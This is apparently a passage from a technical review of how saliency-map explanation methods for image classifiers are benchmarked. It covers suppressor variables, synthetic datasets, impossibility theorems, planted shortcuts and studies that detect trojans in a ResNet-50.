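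A poor result on synthetic images is usually more informative than a good one if its cause would also be present in the real task. Grad-CAM fails on small spheres because its grid is coarse, and the same grid would blur a small copyright tag in the corner of a photograph. RISE's failure on a striped background may disappear when the network is trained on more varied images. So a developer who wants to find small shortcuts should take the CLEVR-XAI result for Grad-CAM seriously, but has little reason to reject RISE because of the stripes.

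## What theory says a correct map can show

The masks in most synthetic benchmarks mark the pixels that carry information about the label. But a network may need other pixels to reach perfect accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether a correct map should highlight those too. Benchmark designers have to decide whether to count these pixels as correct, because the choice determines which methods score well.

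### A perfect model with an uninformative input

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with only two inputs. The label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the label plus noise $\eta$, and the second is the same noise alone:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of an object, which depends on both the object and the lighting, and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall behind it, which depends only on the lighting. The wall's brightness carries no information about the label, so $x_2$ is a suppressor. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ must still use $x_2$ to recover $z$ exactly.

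If $z = -1$ and $\eta = 1.5$, then $x_1 = 0.5$, and a model that used only the sign of $x_1$ would wrongly output 1. Subtracting $x_2 = 1.5$ from $x_1$ gives the correct answer, −1.

The gradient of this model is $(1, -1)$. A gradient map takes absolute values, so it gives the wall as much weight as the object. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.5 to the object and −1.5 to the wall, so the wall's attribution is three times as large as the object's in absolute value.

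The suppressor can also get the larger weight in the model itself. If the two inputs share only part of their noise, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{|w_2|}{|w_1|} = |c|\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations. With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input. Keeping only the highest-ranked features therefore doesn't solve the problem.

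Wilming and colleagues showed mathematically that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and the usual forms of LRP all give the suppressor a non-zero value in this setting. SHAP does so even in its conditional version, which fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the remaining ones. In the example above, the wall alone doesn't change the expected output. Once the object's brightness is known, adding the wall moves the expected output from $E[z \mid x_1]$ to $z$, and SHAP gives the wall half of that change.

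The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use statistics from the training data. One of them, Pattern, computes the covariance between each input and the model's output. The output here is $z$, so the covariance is 1 for the object and 0 for the wall.

Pixel flipping, which is closely similar to the deletion test, treats the suppressor as important because the model makes larger errors without it. Maps that highlight suppressors therefore score higher on deletion, but lower when compared with a mask of informative pixels. The two tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders even if both work as intended.

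### The statistical association property

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature's importance by its statistical relation to the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, state this as a requirement for saliency methods, the statistical association property. If $e_j$ is the value that a method gives to feature $X_j$, and $Y$ is the label, then

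$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

In words, a method may mark a feature as important only if that feature, taken by itself, tells us something about the label.

Haufe and colleagues argue that people already read maps this way. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of tissue will assume the patch is related to the disease. They also give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting the influence of sex from another feature, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

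The property is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be correct. A map of zeros has it, and so does a map computed from the images and labels without access to the network. The second map would highlight the copyright tag for both horse classifiers, although only one of them used it.

The property also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when two switches are in the same position and 0 when they are not. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other, neither provides any information about the label by itself, but together they determine it. The lighting, a suppressor, is also informative only alongside another feature, but it only obscures a measurement, whereas the switches determine the label. Testing one feature at a time can't detect this difference in how the data arose. Wilming and colleagues call their definition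 tentative and leave non-linear problems like this one to later work.

### Should a map include suppressors?

The opposing view is that a map should report whatever the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of SHAP on this question. The interventional version is "true to the model" and changes features independently of each other. The observational version, the conditional one described above, respects the correlations in the data and so is "true to the data". The paper argues that the right choice depends on the application. In its loan example, the interventional values are the better guide for applicants trying to lower their predicted risk by changing one feature.

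It also concludes that being true to the model suits most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the people and circumstances it is applied to. The dispute is still open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests both versions of SHAP. The dispute only partly matches the argument about suppressors, because the version that is true to the data also gives suppressors credit.

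Even the phrase "what the model uses" is ambiguous. Editing only the wall's pixels changes the output of $x_1 - x_2$, but dimming the lamp doesn't, because it changes the wall and the object together. Haufe and colleagues use examples like this to question whether the model is "using" the wall.

A map that includes suppressors is the better starting point for finding faults, because a map that omits something the network uses may hide a fault. Suppressors can themselves cause failures. If the wall's brightness stopped tracking the light on the object, the model would output $z + \eta - \eta'$, where $\eta'$ is the wall's new, unrelated variation. If $\eta'$ varied as much as $\eta$, the noise would have twice the variance it had in $x_1$ alone, so the model would do worse than one that ignored the wall.

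Such a map will also produce false alarms, as maps did with the uninformative watermarks in *Feature salience*. A developer who mistakes the wall for a shortcut and retrains the network without it will make the network less accurate. After a map highlights a region, the developer should therefore check separately whether the region is associated with the label, for example by counting how often a watermark appears in each class.

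### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested saliency methods by the stricter standard, under which highlighting a suppressor is an error. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris. There are four problems:

| Problem | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left corner, or an L near the bottom right |
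| Multiplicative | The same shapes and places, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L, at a random position and rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, added with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |

Each problem has three kinds of background: independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so background pixels next to a shape give some information about the noise inside it and are therefore suppressors.

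The team generated 40,000 images per dataset and tested 16 saliency methods on a multi-layer network without convolutions and a small convolutional network, plus a linear model for the linear problem. They used three metrics. Precision and importance mass accuracy correspond to the rank and mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. The third is a rescaled earth mover's distance:

$$\text{EMD score} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of moving the map's values onto the mask}}{\text{largest distance between two pixels}}$$

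Higher scores are better here, unlike with the distances reported for TXUXI. Clark and colleagues included mass accuracy because a network might use only part of a shape, and this metric doesn't penalise a map for showing only that part.

No method was best overall. In most cases, scores were lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as the team expected from suppressors. The convolutional and non-convolutional networks often had similar accuracy but very different maps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the Pattern idea to neural networks, did well on the linear problem and best on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a newer extension, PatternLocal, and Haufe and colleagues report that it improves results on non-linear benchmarks.

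On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector called a Laplace filter beat nearly all the saliency methods on the moving shapes and on XOR.

This result is less damning than it sounds. A Laplace filter responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and the team blurred the background noise far more than the shapes, so almost the only abrupt changes left were at the shapes' outlines. The filter would have found the shapes just as easily if the network had ignored them.

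The comparison between backgrounds also has a weakness, because the strength of the shapes usually differed between independent and smoothed noise. The team adjusted the strength to reach at least 80% accuracy. In the multiplicative problem, it was 0.64 for one background and 0.04 for the other. Only XOR used the same strength for both.

These settings also suggest that the models used the suppressors. In the linear problem, the linear model's accuracy rose from 89.7% on independent noise to 100% on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were weaker there, probably because it could cancel much of the noise. A faithful map of that model might well highlight the background and score lower as a result. A low score on XAI-TRIS therefore shows that a map includes pixels unrelated to the label, but not necessarily that it misrepresents the network.

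The XOR problem works like the two switches, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as correct because they are associated with the label "by construction". That is sensible, but the mask then comes from knowing how the program made the images rather than from the statistical property itself.

### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee

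A developer might give up on learning about the label and ask only how the network behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can't reliably answer even questions about how a limited change in one feature affects the output, such as whether the prediction from an X-ray is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark.

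The main theorem covers methods that are both complete (the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Two networks show the problem, each with a single input whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1. Network A always outputs 0. Network B's output falls steadily from 0 at the baseline to −1 at an input of 0.8, then climbs steeply, passes through 0 at an input of 1 and keeps rising. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and at the actual input, so any complete method must give the input an attribution of zero in both. But a small change to the actual input has no effect on A's output and a large effect on B's.

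The opposite error is also possible. In Sundararajan and colleagues' ReLU example, Integrated Gradients gives the input an attribution of 1, although small changes to the input have no effect. They counted the gradient of zero as a weakness, but it correctly describes the effect of a small change.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes being considered, which a black image usually does. The set of possible networks must also be rich enough to include functions that bend as B does, and ordinary ReLU networks are. The theorem then says that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

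$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that a test detects that the output depends on the feature when it does, and specificity is the probability that it finds no dependence when there is none. Both are calculated for the worst case among the possible networks. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and no test based on these attributions can guarantee a better trade-off.

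This result shows that misleading networks exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained images. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but were also near random on images.

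The image experiments changed only one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about a watermark covering hundreds of pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test groups.

The results leave several options open. All the methods work on linear models. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness or linearity. A developer can also change the feature and run the network again. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the developer wants to detect a change of $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$, then $n$ random trials on one feature never raise a false alarm and have

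$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels would take roughly 20,000 for a similar guarantee. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed far fewer for the horse pictures because they removed the whole tag at once. The theorem doesn't rule out using a map as they did, to suggest ideas that someone then tests.

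Other impossibility results concern features that duplicate each other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for each feature fail even on very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. Equally accurate networks may rely on different copies of the same cue, so a faithful ranking has to change from one network to the next. Anyone building a benchmark with two identical watermarks would therefore need to find out which one each network uses.

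### Gradients that highlight the wrong half

The gradient is a correct answer to Bilodeau's question about small changes, but it can still fail to show which part of an image identifies the class. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) demonstrated this with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image.

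In ordinary networks, the gradient highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. They also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset, for a very wide network with one hidden layer.

The network is probably sensitive to the empty block because it has learned to detect digits there. The block isn't a suppressor, since it contains no noise to cancel. Drawing part of a digit in it might well change the output. If so, the gradient correctly shows what the network would respond to, but it will mislead a viewer who takes it to show where the network detected the digit.

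In networks trained on adversarial perturbations, by contrast, the gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the other block. This was true of both a ResNet-18 and a simpler network.

Shah and colleagues found a similar difference on photographs and other standard image collections, using a variant of ROAR called DiffROAR. DiffROAR trains one set of networks on only the highest-ranked pixels of each image and another on only the lowest-ranked, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. A negative result means the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful. Gradients from ordinary networks passed this test on house numbers but could fail badly on other images, while gradients from adversarially trained networks passed consistently. DiffROAR still relies on retraining, so the shapes of the masks may reveal the class, as they do in ROAR. BlockMNIST avoids this problem because the digit's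 position is known.

Adversarial training produces a different network, so the new network's clearer maps can't show what is wrong with the original. A developer who wants those maps has to deploy the adversarially trained network and accept whatever else the training changed.

### Choosing the question before the mask

Haufe and colleagues recommend finding out what users need to know and defining the problem formally before designing a method, and only then testing the method on ground-truth data. The same order makes sense for a dataset. The correct mask depends on the question, as three of the examples show:

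| Question | Wall brightness | Empty block in BlockMNIST | Copyright tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it associated with the label in the training data? | No | No | Yes |
| Would changing it alone affect the output? | Yes | Probably, in an ordinary network | Yes, for the Fisher vector model |
| Should the label depend on it? | No | No | No |

For a shortcut the network has learned, the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the third is no. A saliency map can help answer only the second. If a benchmark combines all three in a single mask, a low score may mean only that the map and the benchmark address different questions.

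Designers of a benchmark for finding faults should specify a change to the image, such as removing a whole watermark, and measure how it affects the network's output. The dataset should include cues that the network ignores, because otherwise a method that highlights every conspicuous object could get a perfect score. It should also include cues that the network uses but that are not associated with the label, to show how often a map would lead a developer to look for a shortcut that doesn't exist.

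## Classifiers with faults planted on purpose

Developers want saliency maps to find faults in a network, and researchers can test this use directly by planting a fault. They add a shortcut to the training images, train a network on them, confirm that the network relies on the shortcut, and check whether the maps reveal it. Because the researchers know what the network relies on, they can count a map as correct when it highlights a shortcut in the background, whereas benchmarks based on human markings would penalise it.

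### Making sure the network uses the fault

A network won't necessarily use a planted cue. If someone adds a watermark to every X-ray of a diseased lung, a network can still learn to recognise the disease and ignore the watermark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou and colleagues address this by changing the labels as well as the images. They first reassign labels so that an image's original content predicts its label less well, then insert a new feature that predicts the new labels. If the original content doesn't predict the new labels at all, a network can beat chance only by using the inserted feature.

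A classifier can also rely on the absence of a feature. Suppose images in one class have a watermark in the left corner and images in the other have one in the right. A network can classify them all by checking only the left corner, so a faithful map for an image in the second class might highlight the empty left corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the correct answer every region that any of the insertions could have altered, even regions left unaltered in the image being explained.

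### Clean networks and edge filters

Even when a network certainly relies on a watermark, a saliency map may highlight the watermark for some other reason. Watermarks are often bright with sharp edges, and some methods might highlight these features whatever the network does. If a watermark covers 5% of an image and gets 30% of the map's total value, this suggests that the method detected the network's reliance on it only if the watermark gets a smaller share in the map of a network that ignores it.

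Experimenters therefore need to run the same watermarked test images through a clean network, ideally one with the same design and trained on the same images without the shortcut. Yang (2019) also compared networks, using BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, and found that some methods are more likely than others to overestimate the importance of features.

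A second baseline is an edge filter, such as the Laplace filter from the XAI-TRIS tests. It compares the brightness $x$ of each pixel with that of its four neighbours:

$$L_{i,j} = x_{i-1,j} + x_{i+1,j} + x_{i,j-1} + x_{i,j+1} - 4x_{i,j}$$

The filter doesn't use the network, so if a saliency method locates a planted watermark no better than the filter does, its success isn't evidence that it reveals anything about the network.

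### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults at different stages of building and using a classifier and compared the maps from 15 saliency methods.

| Fault | How the team planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | All birds on a sky background, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
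| Wrong labels | 10% of training labels flipped | Little visible difference from maps made with the correct label |
| Reset weights | Random weights from the top layer down | No change for several methods when only the upper layers were random |
| Unfamiliar images | Images of clothing given to networks trained on other subjects | Maps that often looked normal |

The shortcut network had five convolutional layers. It gave 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests the label that went with the background, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team scored the network's saliency maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

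Against a mask that weights the whole background equally, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, probably because they concentrate their value on a few pixels. A second mask weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. However, a method scores high on this test if its map of the background barely changes when an animal is added, so an edge filter would probably do well too. The team's baseline was a map of random noise, which scores almost zero and is much easier to beat than an edge filter.

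*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused this design to check a new set of faithfulness tests. Both the new tests and the SSIM scores favoured a version of Integrated Gradients that smooths and squares the values, so squaring doesn't always hurt the results the way it did with the first mask.

The result for unfamiliar images suggests that judging maps by eye can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues took small pictures of clothing and compared gradient maps from a network trained on clothing with those from a network trained on handwritten digits. The maps had a fairly high SSIM of 0.70, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

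The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs, a network's predictions and saliency maps from one of three methods, then rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the normal network, the shortcut network and the network with wrong labels were 4, 2 and 1 with plain gradients, 4, 2 and 2 with SmoothGrad, and 3, 3 and 1 with Integrated Gradients.

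Most people who rated the shortcut network noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. Participants rejected the networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A shortcut may cause few wrong predictions until conditions change, so people need the maps most for this fault. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on the predictions because they knew something about dogs, and that people without this knowledge might behave differently.

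### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Anyone scoring the maps of birds and dogs knew in advance to check the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines a harder case, in which an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital's tag.

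They used X-rays of hands (to estimate the bone age of children), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dog breeds. They planted three shortcuts, each tied to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. To check that a network relied on a shortcut $c$ for class $j$, they took images without the shortcut that the network $f$ did not already assign to that class, added the shortcut, and counted how many changed to $j$:

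$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If the network's prediction changes for 180 of 200 such images, the score is 0.9. The team called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut. The score is strong evidence because it comes from changing the image and running the network again.

The table gives the SSIM between the map of a tagged image and a mask of the tag. The first number is for the faulty network and the second for the clean network, which should score much lower.

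| Method | Hands | Knees | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers show that much of the methods' apparent success at finding the tag has nothing to do with the fault. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. Guided Backpropagation, which did best in the first numbers, also had the highest score for the clean network on all three datasets. An engineer who saw a bright tag in one of these maps would have little idea whether her network relied on it.

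The engineer may also have only images without the tag. To simulate this, the team compared the faulty and clean networks' maps of untagged images. High similarity means that she would not notice the fault from the maps. The SSIM was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal unknown shortcuts. The lower scores don't quite establish this. By the team's own rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But an engineer who has no clean network to compare with can make little use of that difference. Even with one, she wouldn't know what caused the difference, because maps from two clean networks trained from different starting weights may also differ.

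None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou's team also found saliency methods ineffective for shortcuts that are hard to see.

The study also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency methods, but it missed the blur. The study also tested explanations that rank the training images by their influence on a prediction. More of the top-ranked images contained the shortcut when the network was faulty, but a user would have to know which test image to start from and what to look for.

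Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
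| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad had some effect. People without a warning gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with the maps and 4 without them, a difference the team marks as statistically significant. But a rating of 3 is neutral and may not stop a hospital from using the network.

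*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on this task, so that saliency maps, for example, can be compared with influential training images.

### Trojans in an ImageNet classifier

A tag or a stripe is a fairly simple shortcut in a fairly small dataset. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Their faults were trojans, in which a chosen trigger makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. There were 12, four of each type:

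| Type | Trigger | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | 92% to 98% |
| Style | A visual style applied to the whole image | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An everyday object that is already in the photograph | 31% to 43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of the faults. Casper and colleagues used triggers that people can see, unlike those security researchers usually study, because they wanted to know whether interpretability tools help people find faults.

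They tested 16 saliency methods on the patch trojans only, using 100 images that already contained a patch. They ran the software's standard implementations on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same trojans. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask of the patch, and used an edge filter as the baseline.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the filter. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the filter on average. The other ten did not, including LRP and Integrated Gradients, which had some of the best results on synthetic images. According to the milder summary on the project's website, some methods beat the filter "but not by much", and the rest aren't necessarily useless.

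Occlusion works by sliding a square over the image, so it may have done well partly because the faults were small pasted pictures. Casper and colleagues caution that the method has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

The correlation score can also be almost the same for a correct map and a badly wrong one. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the patch covers eight of them, and the network recognises the patch by only four of those eight. A map that marks just those four is exactly right, and its correlation with the mask is 0.69. A map that marks all eight, plus eight others that have nothing to do with the trojan, is badly wrong, but its correlation is 0.68.

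This test did not include a clean network. Casper and colleagues see training only one network as an advantage, and it does mean the benchmark takes less computation to run. But a method that highlights anything pasted into a photograph would score well whether or not the network had learned the trojan. The edge filter detects this problem only for methods that respond to edges, not for those that respond to, say, unusual colours.

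### Searching for a trigger without an example

In practice, a developer looking for a trojan has no image that contains the trigger. Feature synthesis methods don't need one. They create a picture and keep adjusting it to raise the network's score for a chosen class, which may reveal the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. They showed the resulting pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time.

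The table shows the share of correct answers for the four best methods and for all nine sets of pictures together. The averages for each type are calculated from the results for individual trojans.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (patches from an image generator) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
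| The same idea with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (a search for real images with a similar effect) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualisation of the target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |

The overall figure of 49% averages good results for natural objects with results for styles that are no better than guessing. Natural objects are probably the most realistic of the three types, because a network trained on ordinary photographs can easily learn to associate an object in the scene with a label, much as the horse classifier did with the copyright tag.

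Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less" than saliency methods. But the two were scored differently. A program scored the saliency maps by correlation, while for the synthesis methods people chose the triggers from a list. A person who looked at a saliency map of an image with a trojan patch would also see the patch, and might guess the trigger from that alone. The stronger argument for synthesis is that a saliency map can't highlight a trigger that isn't in any of the developer's images.

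Trojans may also be easier to find than ordinary faults. Casper and colleagues point out that a trojan creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the classifier's answer. They add that their results may depend on the design of their survey, which used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions. They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but people did better.

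### The 2024 competition

The team then invited others to beat the 49% record. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries with new methods. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of the generator method. The original network also contained four secret trojans, each triggered by an everyday object, and entrants could use any method to look for them.

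| Entry | Approach | Secret trojans found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Patches from a retrained image generator | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson | TextCAVs, which tests the network's sensitivity to words | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | A synthesised trigger, described in words and redrawn by an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Synthesised examples of the target class | 3 of 4 |
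| Nguyen | SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

None of the five entries relied on saliency maps. The two that found every secret trojan both compared the faulty network with a clean one. Nicolson's method listed the concepts to which the faulty network was sensitive and an ordinary ImageNet network was not. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. A clean ImageNet network is easy to download, but a hospital that has trained a classifier on its own scans may have no similar clean network to compare it with.

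Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method helped people identify each patch and natural-feature trojan, but the style trojans remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues suggest that either current methods can't represent a style well, or people can't recognise one from the pictures the methods produce.

### Watermarks with nothing to tell

The false alarms in the 2022 study raise the question of how much a map depends on the network at all. Clark and colleagues examined this in February 2026, with the copyright tag on the horse pictures in mind. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and trained the classifiers described earlier under three conditions. In the confounded condition, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced condition, it was on half of each, so it gave no information about the label. In the third, no training image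 had a watermark. They repeated each condition with five random divisions of the data and five sets of starting weights.

The confounded networks' score on balanced images fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. If saliency maps reveal shortcuts, the watermark should be much more prominent in maps of the confounded networks.

Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and measured the relative importance of the watermarked area $W$:

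$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of the pixels in } W}{\text{average importance of all pixels in the image}}$$

A value of 1 means that pixels in the area are, on average, no more important than the average pixel in the map. Values were close to 1 for photographs without a watermark and about 2 for photographs with one. The watermarked photographs had values of about 2 under all three conditions, even in maps of networks that had never seen the watermark in training.

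The team then calculated how much of the variation in these values each factor explained. The first column covers all three conditions, and the second compares the confounded condition with the balanced one.

| Method | Watermark present or absent in the test image | Watermark informative or uninformative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
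| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon version | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 54% | 3% |

For comparison, the presence of a watermark explained 39% of the variation for a Laplace filter and 51% for the photograph's brightness.

To find out why the maps highlighted the watermark, the team reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures stayed the same, and the networks learned them equally well. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark, and Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. This is probably because all three methods depend on a pixel's numerical value, and the bright watermark now had values close to zero. A developer's conclusion about what the network relied on would therefore depend on an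 arbitrary choice of colour encoding. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, apparently because of its edges.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. When brightness was a shortcut, the networks' score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, a far larger drop than with the watermark. But all methods except Deconvolution mainly gave the brightness channel more importance in brighter photographs, whether or not the network had learned to rely on brightness. Deconvolution came closer to the desired result, because it gave brightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images only when brightness had been informative in training.

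### Does the map depend on the network?

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the test image, and only slightly what the network has learned. The evidence for this is good, but weaker than the percentages make it look.

The figure of 3% is low partly because the team included photographs without a watermark, where the conditions can hardly differ. Suppose a method always gave a watermark 2.2 for a confounded network and 1.8 for a balanced one, and gave the same area 1.0 for either network when there was no watermark. A single watermarked photograph would always be enough to tell the two networks apart, yet the training condition would explain less than 4% of the variation and the presence of the watermark 93%. The distributions for watermarked photographs alone are better evidence. For every method except the alpha-beta version of LRP,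 the values for confounded and balanced networks overlap so much that the difference is hard to see.

The team also took the absolute values of the maps, which removed the distinction between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat". The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a confounded network but favor neither class in a balanced one, and the signs in the maps might have revealed this difference.

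The networks that never saw a watermark in training are an imperfect control, because the watermark must still have affected their output. They scored 0.90 on photographs without watermarks, but 0.85 on the same photographs when most of the dogs had one. A faithful map should therefore give the watermark some importance. The balanced networks are a better control because their scores barely changed, although they may still have used the watermark as a suppressor. Running each network on the same photograph with and without the watermark would allow a direct comparison between the change in its output and the importance the map gives the watermark.

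The shortcut was also fairly weak. Ranking the photographs by the watermark alone would give a score of 0.80, and the confounded networks clearly still used the animals. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, adding the shortcut changed the prediction in more than 85% of cases. The difference between faulty and clean networks was also larger in that study for some methods, at least on the X-rays of hands.

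The study tested five methods at their default settings, on small networks with three convolutional layers. It did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion, which did best on the trojans. Clark and colleagues accept that what a network has learned may still play some part, and that other network designs may give different results.

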